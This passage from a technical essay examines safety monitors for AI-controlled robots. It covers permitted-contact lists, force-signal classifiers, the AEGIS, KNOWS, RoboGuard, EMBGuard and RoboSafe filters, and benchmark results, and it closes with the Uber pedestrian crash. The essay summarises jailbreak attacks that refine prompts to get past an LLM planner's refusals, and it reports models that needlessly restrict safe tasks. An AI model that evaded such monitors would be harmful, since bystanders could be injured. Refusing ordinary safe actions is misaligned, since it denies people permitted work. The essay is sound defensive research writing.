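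These entries depend on each other. With the speeds and stopping time from the earlier separation example, the gap closes by 0.89 metres before the arm stops, so the monitor has to intervene when the man is 1.89 metres away. If a slower camera doubles the deadline to 0.2 seconds, that distance rises to 2.15 metres. In a small kitchen, the arm would have to move more slowly to get past him.

An F-16 pilot can interrupt Auto-GCAS or switch it off, which helped pilots to trust it. The AI model driving the robot should not be able to interrupt the monitor or switch it off, since the monitor exists to catch the model's mistakes. People near the robot need an emergency stop, but on this arm the button must not open the gripper or let the kettle drop.

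If there are several monitors, the specification must also rank them. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence. A system with separate monitors may avoid the ground first and cross the geofence as a result. A single system that considers both limits might find a manoeuvre that satisfies both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. The same choice arises for a household robot when its collision monitor calls for hard braking and its balance monitor prohibits it.

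## Does the monitor need to know the task?

To take a cup from a shelf, a robot must touch the cup without touching the vase beside it. A monitor that measures only distance cannot tell these two contacts apart, because the gripper reaches zero distance from an object in both. A barrier function that enforces a clearance around every object prevents the robot from picking anything up. If engineers switch off the check for every object, the robot can pick up the cup but may also knock the vase off the shelf.

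A monitor needs some way to separate wanted contact from unwanted contact when a task is contact-rich. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) uses that term for tasks that cannot succeed without dynamic, sustained contact. These include cutting vegetables, pushing a box and massaging a person, while tasks such as driving around a chair are not contact-rich and avoid the problem.

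### A list of permitted contacts

Planning software for robot arms normally rejects any movement in which two bodies touch, unless that pair is on a list of exceptions. PickNik's documentation for MoveIt describes such a list, a table called the Allowed Collision Matrix, whose examples include a part of the gripper and the object the robot is grabbing. Viam's *Allow specific frames to collide* describes a similar list and explains that a gripper has to touch what it grasps.

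Such a list reveals very little about the task, because the monitor receives only pairs of bodies, not the instruction. But a plain entry removes the check for that pair, so the gripper may hit the cup at any speed. The ROS code reference for the same table also includes a conditional entry, which permits a contact only if it passes a test. An engineer could use one to let a kettle touch a trivet with its base but not its spout. Entries should also expire, because the cup becomes an obstacle again once the robot has put it down.

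A factory engineer can write the list of permitted contacts once for each product, but a household robot may get a new instruction every few minutes, so software has to work out its list from the instruction or from the model driving the robot.

### One force limit for every contact

A monitor needs no task information if it permits every contact up to a certain force, but that limit must be high enough for the forces the task requires. In one of the real-robot tasks in *ForceWAM* (2026), the arm drags its tool along a force scale with a target of 10 newtons, and a trial succeeds only if the force stays between 5 and 15 newtons. A limit below 15 newtons would interrupt some trials that would otherwise succeed.

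If the vase weighs half a kilogram, is 30 centimetres tall and has a base 8 centimetres across, a sideways push of 0.65 newtons at the rim tips it over. A 15-newton limit permits a push 23 times as strong. A single limit works better for people, because the force limits in the earlier collision examples were 140 newtons or more.

### The shape of the force signal

Deliberate and accidental touches also differ in how the force changes over time. Li, Ye and Wu (2019), in *A Virtual Sensor for Collision Detection and Distinction with Conventional Industrial Robots*, define a contact as a relatively long-lasting force and a collision as a large, brief one. They note that a single threshold cannot separate the two, because a firm push can be as strong as a knock.

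They run two observers side by side. One is the momentum observer described earlier, whose residual r follows any outside torque. The other produces a residual r* that responds mainly to sudden changes. In the notation of control engineering, its response to an outside torque is

K₁s / ((s + K₁)(s + K₂))

where s is the frequency variable and K₁ and K₂ are gains. If the torque rises steadily at a rate ρ, r* settles at ρ/K₂, so it depends on how fast the torque rises and not on how large it becomes. With gains of 50 and 10 per second, a push that builds to 20 newton-metres over one second takes r* to only 2 newton-metres. If the same torque builds up in 20 milliseconds, r* peaks at about 13.

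The monitor reports a collision when r* passes its threshold. If only r passes its own threshold, the monitor reports a deliberate contact when the signal lasts long enough and otherwise treats it as a disturbance.

This rule suits a person guiding an arm by hand, the use Li and colleagues had in mind. It does not help much with the cup and the vase, because a gripper closing briskly on the cup can produce a sharper force than a forearm leaning slowly into the vase.

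Tasks that involve constant contact need a further step. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction*, Lippi, Gillini and colleagues (2021) had a robot arm wipe a table with a sponge, so the table exerted a force on the arm throughout. They built a statistical model of the normal force from five demonstrations and subtracted the modeled force from the measured force. One neural network then detected whether a person was touching the arm, and another classified whether the touch was deliberate. The monitor therefore needs some task information, the force to expect from the table during wiping, but not the user's reason for wiping it.

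The second network classified 89 percent of the time samples correctly for the person whose touches had trained it, and 82 percent for four new people. For the new people, it recognised only 65.7 percent of the samples of accidental contact. Some of the error occurs because the network needs several samples before it can classify a contact. Still, the arm yields to a deliberate touch and moves away after an accidental one, so if the network misclassifies a collision, the arm responds wrongly for at least a moment.

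### AEGIS: working from the instruction

A monitor can also use the instruction to work out what the robot should avoid. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built a safety filter called AEGIS that does this for an existing VLA without retraining it. AEGIS works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image and names the single most critical obstacle, such as a red milk carton.
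2. An object detector finds the named object in the image, and depth readings from two viewpoints turn it into a cloud of points.
3. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses those points. A second ellipsoid, of fixed size, encloses the gripper.
4. A barrier function keeps the ellipsoids apart by correcting each command as little as possible.

The barrier function is the distance from the obstacle's ellipsoid to a plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid. While this distance is positive, the plane separates the two ellipsoids. The gain α is 10 per second, so a gripper approaching head-on at 0.2 metres per second starts to slow only when it is 2 centimetres from the obstacle's ellipsoid. Computing the correction takes about a third of a millisecond.

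To test AEGIS, the researchers created SafeLIBERO by adding household objects as obstacles to 16 simulated tasks from LIBERO, a common benchmark for VLAs. Each task has one version with the obstacle near the target and one with the obstacle in the robot's path, which makes 32 scenarios. Each scenario has 50 episodes with randomised object positions, for a total of 1,600 episodes. The tasks come from four suites, and the suite called Long has the longest tasks.

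The table gives the results for π0.5 with and without AEGIS. In the last row, the model could move the gripper but not rotate it.

| Suite | No collision, π0.5 alone | No collision, with AEGIS | Task success, π0.5 alone | Task success, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
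| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Average without rotation | 18.7% | 77.9% | 50.9% | 68.1% |

Another VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, did worse than π0.5. With rotation, it avoided collisions in about 11 percent of episodes, based on its results on the four suites. The printed average of 5.7 percent does not match those results.

AEGIS raised both task success and safety in three of the four suites, because an unfiltered arm often knocks an obstacle in front of its target. In the fourth suite, Long, task success fell by 8 points. Hu and colleagues explain that a correction can push the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusually high ones, and the VLA may not recover.

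These figures leave out how often the robot finished the task without a collision. With averages of 68.9 and 67.5 percent, the share could be anywhere from 36 to 67.5 percent. Two later studies ran AEGIS again and measured it. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) used a different model to name the obstacle and ran all 1,600 episodes. The robot avoided collisions in 69.3 percent of them, succeeded in 64.9 percent and did both in 49.8 percent, compared with 15.1 percent for π0.5 alone. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller sample and got 64.7, 62.8 and 47.2 percent. Both studies came fairly close to the original averages, but they show that a robot with AEGIS completes only about half its tasks without a collision.

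According to Agarwal, the benchmark's code records a collision when the obstacle moves by more than a millimetre, so some of the failures are light nudges. It can also record one when the robot pushes another object into the obstacle without touching the obstacle itself.

### What the AEGIS theorem covers

Hu and colleagues prove that under AEGIS the gripper cannot hit the obstacle, but collisions occurred in 31 percent of episodes. The proof assumes that the model identifies the right obstacle, the software selects the right points, each ellipsoid completely encloses its object, and the gripper starts clear of the obstacle.

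AEGIS does not always satisfy these assumptions. Its software removes stray readings by discarding the 20 percent of points farthest from the centre of the cloud. If those points belong to the handle of a jug, the ellipsoid may not enclose the handle. Agarwal kept the same ellipsoid-fitting method and found a median error of 21 millimetres in the position of the ellipsoid's centre, which is about the distance at which a gripper moving at 0.2 metres per second begins to slow.

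The theorem also covers only the end of the arm, so its guarantee can hold even while the forearm sweeps a vase off the shelf. Agarwal added ellipsoids around the wrist and forearm, and the collision rate with stationary obstacles fell from 31.3 to 25.2 percent. With his full system, a small physical arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes instead of 11, but it completed 11 placements instead of 13. There is less physical evidence for AEGIS itself, which Hu and colleagues tried on two real tasks, presenting the results as a video.

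AEGIS uses the instruction to find what to avoid, but its filter has no information about where the arm should go next. Park, Hong and colleagues supply some of that information by reading the VLA's next few planned movements. If the obstacle blocks the planned path, their software proposes a detour that returns to it. The barrier function remains a hard limit. The share of safe successes rose from 47.2 to 49.7 percent, an increase of eight episodes out of 320, which could easily be chance.

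### Reading the target from the model's attention

In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify the target from the VLA's own attention heads. A VLA has many of these small components, which weight parts of the input by how much they should influence the output. The researchers recorded every head in π0.5 during four episodes and chose the one that concentrated most on the object the robot was currently supposed to reach.

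The KNOWS filter adds up this head's attention on each object over recent camera frames and divides the total by the object's area in the image, so that large objects don't score higher just because of their size. If one object's score leads by a wide enough margin, the filter treats that object as the target and everything else as an obstacle. Otherwise, it treats every object as an obstacle, which may stop the robot from grasping the cup but still protects the vase.

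Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds, so KNOWS can update the target at every step, for example when the robot has picked up an object and turns to the place where it should put the object. Tracking the objects takes much longer. The whole filter needs 49 milliseconds, and the control loop allows 50.

The tests of KNOWS used SafeLIBERO and an added version in which the obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds and then stops. They did not include AEGIS itself. The comparison filter imitates AEGIS's design with one ellipsoid that never moves after the start, and it receives the obstacle's true outline from the simulator. The table shows averages over the four suites.

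| Obstacles | Filter | Collisions | Task success | Success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | None | 82.3% | 56.4% | 15.8% |
| Stationary | Fixed ellipsoid | 20.8% | 70.4% | 59.4% |
| Stationary | KNOWS | 27.4% | 69.3% | 56.8% |
| Moving | None | 76.3% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| Moving | Fixed ellipsoid | 70.8% | 63.5% | 25.5% |
| Moving | KNOWS | 26.9% | 69.1% | 55.8% |

With stationary obstacles, KNOWS had somewhat more collisions than the fixed ellipsoid. This is unsurprising because the fixed ellipsoid had perfect information about the obstacle. With moving obstacles, KNOWS had a collision rate 44 percentage points lower than the fixed ellipsoid's.

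Most of that gain probably comes from tracking the obstacle, not from reading attention. A fixed ellipsoid goes out of date as soon as the obstacle moves, however the monitor identified it. Agarwal's filter identifies the obstacle once, from the instruction and an image, and then follows it through the camera images. Across six conditions, five of them with a moving obstacle, it cut collisions from 65.6 to 27.3 percent without reading the VLA's attention, compared with 35.7 percent for the original AEGIS code. The obstacles moved differently in the KNOWS test, so the figures are not directly comparable, but Agarwal's results show that a monitor can cope with moving obstacles without access to the VLA.

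KNOWS also protects only the end of the arm from collisions. It describes its barrier function as a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate that no collision can occur.

### When the monitor shares the model's mistakes

KNOWS uses the VLA's attention to select the target, so this step lacks the independence from the driving model that Kim and colleagues recommend. If the VLA reaches for the vase by mistake while attending to it, the filter exempts the vase and lets the gripper hit it.

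Suppose a VLA reaches for the wrong object in 5 percent of tasks. A monitor that identifies the target separately and is wrong 10 percent of the time would miss the mistake in 0.5 percent of tasks, if the two kinds of error are independent. A monitor that copies its target from the VLA would miss all of these mistakes.

VLAs often make this kind of mistake when the instruction is unfamiliar. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept the scenes from LIBERO but asked for different objects. π0.5, the model that both AEGIS and KNOWS filter, touched the requested object in 30.8 percent of episodes and the object from its original training task in 65.6 percent. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a model told to pick up a bottle of salad dressing made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters, and it still reached for the usual spot after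 the researchers removed the bottle.

Park, Zhang and colleagues tested KNOWS with SafeLIBERO's own instructions, so their results don't show how often it would exempt the wrong object in such cases. They also compared the attention on the correct target early in each of 80 episodes from the Long suite with the episode's outcome. When a successful episode was paired with a failed one, the successful one had more attention on the correct target 89 percent of the time. The filter therefore tends to get its worst information about the target in episodes where the robot goes on to fail.

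A monitor that works from the instruction is better protected against these mistakes. If the user asks for the cup and the VLA heads for the vase, AEGIS can still block the gripper, as long as its vision-language model has named the vase as the obstacle. But if the user asks for "the glass" and there are two, the monitor and the VLA may both choose the wrong one. The naming model can also make mistakes on its own. In 6 of 624 episodes, Agarwal's naming model chose the same plausible but incorrect phrase, and the filter guarded a different object. The overall collision rate was no worse than with the correct names, so the fault would not have shown up in an average.

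A monitor could cross-check the two sources by taking one target from the instruction and another from the VLA's attention, and exempting an object only when the targets match. Otherwise, it would treat everything as an obstacle, as KNOWS already does under uncertainty. The robot would stop more often, but the mismatch would justify the extra stops.

### Supplying the task without the purpose

For the cup, the monitor needs only four facts: the gripper may touch the cup, it may not press harder than a set limit, the permission to touch ends when the cup is back on a surface, and everything else remains an obstacle. None of these depends on whether the user wants to drink from the cup or throw it at someone.

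It is harder to extract those facts from an instruction without also taking in the user's intent. AEGIS's barrier function receives only an ellipsoid, but its vision-language model receives the whole instruction, including any reason the user gives. That reason could influence which obstacle the model names. Developers can test for this by changing only the stated reason, as Karne and Balaji did with intent classifiers. If the permitted contacts change, the reason is affecting the monitor. A simpler safeguard is to remove the reason before the instruction reaches the model.

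The opposite problem is more serious. A user can assign a harmful task, such as "press the knife against his arm". The arm is then the target, so a monitor that exempts every target would exempt it. The list of permitted contacts therefore must not override the protections for people. A massage robot may have permission to touch someone's back, but the force limits for a human back should still apply. No instruction should add a blade to the list of things that may touch skin.

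The monitor also needs more detailed task information when the target is dangerous. Agarwal limits his filter to hazards that the robot should never touch and notes that other tasks need more than a keep-out region. To chop a carrot, a robot has to hold the knife by the handle and cut with the blade, while keeping the blade away from everyone's fingers. A single ellipsoid around the whole knife can't represent that rule because it doesn't distinguish the handle from the blade.

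## Can a monitor recognise dangers that are not a matter of distance or force?

A sensor-only monitor cannot detect semantic hazards, which depend on what the objects are and how they are placed or handled. A robot can hand someone a knife handle first or blade first at the same distance, speed and force. It can put a soft toy on a shelf or a hot stove with the same movement, and set a glass of water beside a fruit bowl or a socket. An object-aware monitor can detect these hazards, but only if it recognises the objects and identifies why the combination is dangerous before the robot finishes the act.

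### The same movement with different objects

A sensor-only monitor makes the same decision in two scenes if the positions, speeds, forces and proposed command are the same. No threshold can therefore make it stop the robot at a stove but allow the same command at a shelf when those measurements match.

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from pairs of tasks, one safe and one dangerous. The two tasks share a setting and a type of movement, and differ only in the object that creates the danger and the matching words in the instruction. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on either a tray or a cooktop. In another, it inserts an object into either a harmless slot or a power socket. The benchmark has 51 tasks in seven categories, including fire, electricity, chemicals and contaminated food.

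The researchers trained four VLAs on the safe versions only, then tested them on ten pairs of safe and unsafe versions. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the unsafe ones. Tests on a physical arm with five pairs showed the same problem. This would be expected if the models learn a movement but not the reasons for avoiding it, and it means a robot controlled by a more capable model can need a monitor more.

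A clumsy robot can also look safe because it fails at its tasks. Chen and colleagues therefore recorded whether the robot came within 10 centimetres of the relevant object, reached a nearly irreversible point, and finished the task. A robot that carries the power bank to the cooktop but fumbles the release has not avoided the hazard, even though it failed the task.

Engineers can write some semantic hazards into the geometry by hand. The required clearance then depends on both objects: half a metre between a glass of water and a laptop, for example, but none between the glass and a sink. For a knife, let b be a unit vector pointing from the handle to the tip and e a unit vector pointing from the knife to the person. The rule

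b · e ≤ 0

stops the tip from pointing towards the person. The product is 1 when the tip points straight at them and −1 when the handle does. Once software has found the handle and the tip, a safety filter can enforce this like any other geometric limit.

Listing these dangers by hand is difficult because it takes so many rules. Two hundred kinds of object form 19,900 different pairs. Many of the dangers also depend on whether something is hot, full or switched on, and some do not depend on position at all. For example, a fork in a microwave is harmless until someone turns the microwave on. Large language and vision models already contain much of this knowledge, so recent monitors use them instead of a hand-written list.

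### RoboGuard: from plain rules to logic

RoboGuard, the system in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, supervises robots whose driving model writes a plan from a fixed set of functions, such as going to a place or inspecting an object. It works in four steps:

1. Before the robot starts work, its designer writes a few safety rules in plain language and describes the robot's functions. The main tests used three rules: respect privacy, do not harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas.
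2. The robot builds a map of regions and objects. The map records which regions connect and from which region the robot can reach each object.
3. A language model reads the rules and the map, and reasons step by step about what each rule prohibits in this place. It writes the results as constraints in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. This model never receives the user's words.
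4. Software translates the proposed plan into the same notation and checks it against the constraints. If the plan satisfies them all, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise the constraints override the plan.

If region 1 is a construction area, for example, the model might write

G(¬goto(region_1))

which means that at every step the robot must not go to region 1. A rule against blocking a doorway needs a constraint on order:

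G(goto(door) → F(¬goto(door)))

Whenever the robot goes to the door, it must later go somewhere else.

The researchers tested RoboGuard with a planner based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, using maps of a laboratory, an office floor and the outside of an office park. They chose seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as hitting a person or blocking an emergency exit, and worded each in ten ways. Across the three types of environment, this gave 210 runs for each method of attack. The attacks ranged from plain requests to prompts that another program refined to get past the planner's refusals, sometimes with access to RoboGuard's internal state.

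RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans executed from 92.3 percent to 2.3 percent under the strongest attack that did not use access to its internal state. With full access, the share rose to 5.2 percent. On a real wheeled robot, the same kind of attack succeeded with all 35 harmful prompts when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. As with Grover's 15 trials, the sample is small, and a true failure rate of up to about 8 percent would be compatible with this result.

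RoboGuard blocked none of the harmless tasks, but these were easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. They included finding a seat, counting chairs and checking whether a door was closed, and none involved fetching a hammer or a knife. A monitor that never sees the request has to treat a hammer as a possible weapon regardless of who wants it, so it might raise many more false alarms on a carpenter's robot than these tests suggest.

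RoboGuard comes with a theorem that the resulting plan always satisfies the constraints, whatever the planner proposes. The failures came from wrong constraints, which the theorem does not rule out. In some runs, the language model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. When the researchers turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning, unsafe executions in the office maps rose from 4.3 to 12.8 percent, although the theorem held in both cases.

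The constraints also depend on the map. In one trial on the real robot, the map was empty at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. It prohibited driving at a person only after the robot had found one. If the robot's cameras miss someone, RoboGuard will have no constraint to protect that person.

RoboGuard is an object-aware monitor because it receives information about objects and a proposed plan, but not the user's instruction. Its logic is poorly suited to handling braking distances or swinging loads, so it also needs a lower-level geometric monitor.

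### EMBGuard: one image and one action

RoboGuard relies on a map in which software has already named the objects. In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) instead trained a monitor to work directly from a camera image and a short description of the next action, such as "water the plant". The monitor reports whether the action is risky, what type of risk it poses and which objects create that risk. It does not receive the user's instruction, so it too is an object-aware monitor.

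Whether a visible hazard is a reason to stop depends on the action. Watering a plant that stands above a power strip could cause an electric shock, but moving the power strip away is a good idea. The test set pairs 329 real images with actions, and in many of these pairs a hazard is present but the action avoids it, so a monitor that raises an alarm whenever it detects a power strip will score badly.

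The researchers trained two versions of EMBGuard, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, on 15,100 pairs of generated images and actions. The larger version correctly judged whether the action was risky in 54.3 percent of the test cases, compared with 58.4 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested. On a smaller sample, people were right 85.6 percent of the time and both versions of EMBGuard 50.5 percent, which is about chance. None of these models was accurate enough for a robot to rely on, though Choi and colleagues fairly describe EMBGuard as competitive with much larger models.

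False alarms were a large part of the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 83.3 percent of the harmless cases as risky. In simulated household tasks, it caught about 88 percent of the risky steps, but only 22 percent of its alarms were correct. EMBGuard raised fewer false alarms but caught a smaller share of the risky steps.

The general models also detected dangers that are easy to see, such as flames, wet floors and blades, more often than crushing, contamination and toxic chemicals, where the harm depends on what happens next.

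A semantic monitor has to explain its alarm because the right response depends on the hazard. Choi and colleagues gave warnings from several monitors to other models, which chose a corrective action. Their choices matched a human-written plan 90.4 percent of the time when the warning named the right hazard and the right type of risk, and 28.4 percent when it got both wrong. If a monitor mistakes a pan handle sticking over the edge of a stove for a fire risk, the robot might deal with the flame and leave the handle where a child can pull it.

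The smaller version of EMBGuard takes 0.54 seconds per judgement and the larger takes 0.72, both on a powerful graphics processor. It cannot detect a lit stove outside the camera's view, and the researchers did not test it on a physical robot. It also needs a description of the action in words, while a VLA produces only movements. A designer could derive that description from the instruction, after removing the user's reasons, or infer it from the arm's predicted path, but either method could introduce further errors.

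### RoboSafe: dangers that depend on order

EMBGuard assesses a single moment, but a stove that a robot leaves on becomes dangerous only later. *RoboSafe* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) checks the robot's recent actions as well as its next one.

To check the next action, RoboSafe uses a vision-language model that examines the camera image, recalls similar cases from a memory and writes a short test in code. For example, the test might block an action if the robot is holding a knife. To check the order of actions, the model reads the instruction at the start and derives three kinds of rule. One action may have to come before another, such as taking a fork out of a microwave before switching it on. An action may also have to follow another within a set number of steps, such as turning off a stove, or follow it immediately. When the robot is about to break one of these rules, RoboSafe inserts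 the missing action into the robot's plan.

RoboSafe recognises objects as an object-aware monitor does, but it is not strictly a hazard monitor because it reads the user's whole instruction, including any stated reason. Wang and colleagues argue that its reasoning rests on what the robot observes and has done. As evidence, they report that the robot completed only about 5 percent of harmful tasks disguised by role-playing prompts. They did not report the more direct test of changing only the stated reason and checking whether RoboSafe's verdict changed.

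The main tests used three planning agents in a simulated home. The table shows averages across the three.

| Guardrail | Hazardous tasks completed | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules written by people) | 66.2% | 91.2% |
| ThinkSafe (a model that judges each action) | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% |

ThinkSafe did almost as well as RoboSafe on hazardous tasks, but it also stopped three-quarters of the safe ones. AgentSpec's fixed rules seldom interfered with safe tasks, but they missed most of the hazards.

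RoboSafe did much worse on long tasks where the order mattered. It raised the share of safe plans from 10.0 to 36.7 percent, so the agents still failed to produce a safe plan in nearly two-thirds of cases.

Checking and carrying out an action reportedly took only 0.15 seconds with RoboSafe, compared with 0.13 seconds without it. The RoboSafe figure probably covers running the finished code but not the reasoning that produces it, since EMBGuard's much smaller model takes over half a second for its judgement alone.

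RoboSafe also adds its own judgements to its memory, as long as their code runs without errors. Code that runs can still encode a mistake, which the system may retrieve as guidance for a later case.

RoboSafe stopped a small physical arm from swinging a knife about and from dropping a wooden cube on a person lying below. In both cases it intervened after the arm had picked up the object. An arm stopped while holding a knife still needs a fallback that puts the knife down.

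### How well do newer models recognise hazards?

EMBGuard's comparison models are now fairly old, and newer models may not make some of the same errors. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on 1,092 single images and 540 sequences of images. The model must choose whether to proceed, refuse, ask a question or continue with precautions. In the sequences, it can also recover from a failure or call a person. It succeeds completely only if it chooses the right response, identifies the risk and proposes a workable next step.

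The table gives results for the single images. A missed intervention means the model went ahead when it should have refused, asked or taken precautions. A needless restriction means the model did something other than proceed when the task was safe.

| Model | Complete success | Missed interventions | Needless restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 4.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 6.5% | 41.7% |
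| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.8% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3% | 64.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 52.2% | 7.0% | 17.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was very overcautious here too, which supports the finding from EMBGuard's tests. The newer models are better, but they still restrict between two-fifths and half of the safe tasks. Disagreement about the correct answers explains little of this overcaution. Three further experts labelled a sample of the tasks without seeing the benchmark's answers, and their majority choice matched those answers more than 90 percent of the time.

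These error rates would be hard to tolerate at home, where most actions are safe. Suppose that 10 out of every 1,000 actions need an intervention. A monitor with the error rates of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's model, would catch 9 or 10 of them but also interrupt about 490 safe actions, so only one alarm in 50 would be real. The benchmark's scenes are probably harder to judge than those in an ordinary kitchen, so the monitor might do better there, but the false alarm rate would have to fall a great deal before people left it switched on.

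Training improved the balance on single images for the small Qwen model. On the sequences, however, the trained model missed no cases that needed intervention but restricted 71.9 percent of safe tasks. It also called for a person in 55.6 percent of the cases where the robot could have recovered by itself, up from 7.1 percent before training.

GPT-6 Astra did not always respond well to dangers it recognised. In sequences that required precautions, it proposed inadequate handling 27.1 percent of the time even after it had identified the risk and chosen the right type of response. A monitor could avoid some of these errors by choosing from a few fallback actions that engineers have already tested.

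Cui and colleagues also removed parts of the input. On single images, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved complete success in 50.3 percent of cases with the full input, 32.3 percent with only the instruction and 13.2 percent with only the image. These results do not show that a monitor has to read the instruction, because without it the model had no information about what the robot was going to do, whereas a hazard monitor receives the next command. Some of the tasks are also harmful only because of the user's purpose, which a hazard monitor does not judge.

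The results on the sequences are more encouraging for monitors that ignore the instruction. The same model scored 30.7 percent from the images alone and 22.2 percent from the instruction alone, probably because the earlier images showed what the robot was doing. With both the instruction and the images, it scored 57.4 percent, but this fell to 43.1 percent when the researchers removed the earlier images. A monitor should therefore receive several recent frames, not just the latest.

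The images in EmbodiSafety come from generated videos because many of these accidents are too dangerous to stage. ASIMOV-2.0, introduced in *Can AI perceive physical danger and intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), also uses generated images and videos, but bases them on reports of real injuries and on robots' operating limits. Its videos show a safe situation becoming unsafe, so they can test whether a model recognises when to step in. Neither benchmark can show whether a robot's own camera would capture the important detail. For example, an electric hob can be hot without glowing, and a robot would need a heat sensor to detect that.

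### The cost of waiting for a name

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car's software did.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
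|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected her, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | LiDAR detected her, and the software classified her as an unknown object |
| 4.2 | Reclassified her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and began a one-second pause before acting |
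| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began to slow down |

The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour (20 metres per second) when it first detected her, roughly 110 metres away. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared can stop from that speed in about 28 metres, so it had plenty of room to stop. But the software did not recognise the emergency until she was about 23 metres away.

The software predicted her movement from how it had classified her. It assumed that a vehicle would continue along its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept treating her as newly detected even though its sensors had tracked her for several seconds. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

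A check could have used those positions without identifying the object. An object that moves steadily sideways towards the car's lane will probably enter it, whether the object is a person, a bicycle or a shopping trolley. Uber later ran revised software on the same events and told the NTSB that the software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

Uber added the one-second pause in response to false alarms. It wanted to give the software time to confirm a danger, or the human operator time to take over, before the car braked hard. The operator was looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety management. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

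Uber's concern was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for every drifting plastic bag can cause a crash behind it. Recognising harmless objects helps prevent such braking. But the car should have started slowing for an unidentified object on a collision course and kept slowing unless it could establish that the object was harmless.

### Putting slow recognition above fast checks

The same problem arises when a vision-language model watches a robot arm. In the earlier separation example, an arm with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds had to stay 1.09 metres from someone walking towards it. If the arm first waited 0.72 seconds for the larger version of EMBGuard, it and the person would close another 1.87 metres. The required distance would then be almost 3 metres, which is more space than most kitchens have. By contrast, a barrier function can correct a command in less than a millisecond.

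The fast geometric check should therefore run in every control cycle and cover every object, whether or not the recogniser has identified it. The recogniser runs in parallel and changes the limits that the check enforces, so the check never has to wait for it. If the recogniser identifies a full kettle, the required clearance rises from 0.3 to 1.0 metres. If it finds a knife, the rule about the direction of the tip applies.

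The robot has time to wait before a step that is hard to undo, such as letting go of a soft toy above a stove. Chen and colleagues tested a safety layer that gets a verdict from a vision-language model at the start of a task and about every 20 steps after that, and can hold the robot still before it reaches such a step. This gives a slow model enough time, but they found that the layer misses the hazards the model fails to recognise.

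If the recogniser classifies something as dangerous, the monitor should tighten its limits at once. If it classifies something as harmless, the monitor may remove the extra clearance but must keep the minimum that the geometric check requires for every object. If the recogniser crashes or gives no answer, the extra clearance should stay in place.

Verdicts also go out of date. If each judgement takes 0.72 seconds and the next begins when the last one ends, the robot may be relying on an image that is 1.44 seconds old. A person can walk 2.3 metres in that time and sit down in a chair that the monitor believes is empty. One remedy is to let the monitor's belief drift back towards caution as the image ages:

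p(t) = p₀ + (p_v − p₀)e^(−λt)

Here p is the estimated probability that a person is present, p_v is its value in the latest verdict, p₀ is a cautious default, and λ sets how quickly the verdict loses its influence. The required clearance can then lie between the value for an object, c_o, and the value for a person, c_p:

c(t) = c_o + p(t)(c_p − c_o)

Suppose an arm carrying a kettle must stay 0.1 metres from a chair and 1.0 metre from a person. The latest verdict gives a 10 percent chance that someone is in the chair, the default is 80 percent, and λ is 1 per second. The required clearance is 0.19 metres when the image is new, 0.59 after one second and 0.79 after three. The formula should apply only when it increases the clearance. Otherwise, a verdict above 80 percent would fall towards 80 percent, and the arm could move closer to someone in the chair because the monitor had not checked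 a new image.

The monitor can keep an object's name for longer if the fast sensors track the object without interruption, because it is still the same object. If tracking fails, even briefly, the monitor should drop the name, since a different object may now be in the same place. Uber's software instead discarded an object's past positions when its name changed.

This arrangement limits the damage when the recogniser is slow, but it cannot correct a misidentification. If the recogniser classifies the kettle as a vase, the robot keeps only the ordinary clearance while carrying boiling water.

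## What is gained and what is lost by ignoring intent?

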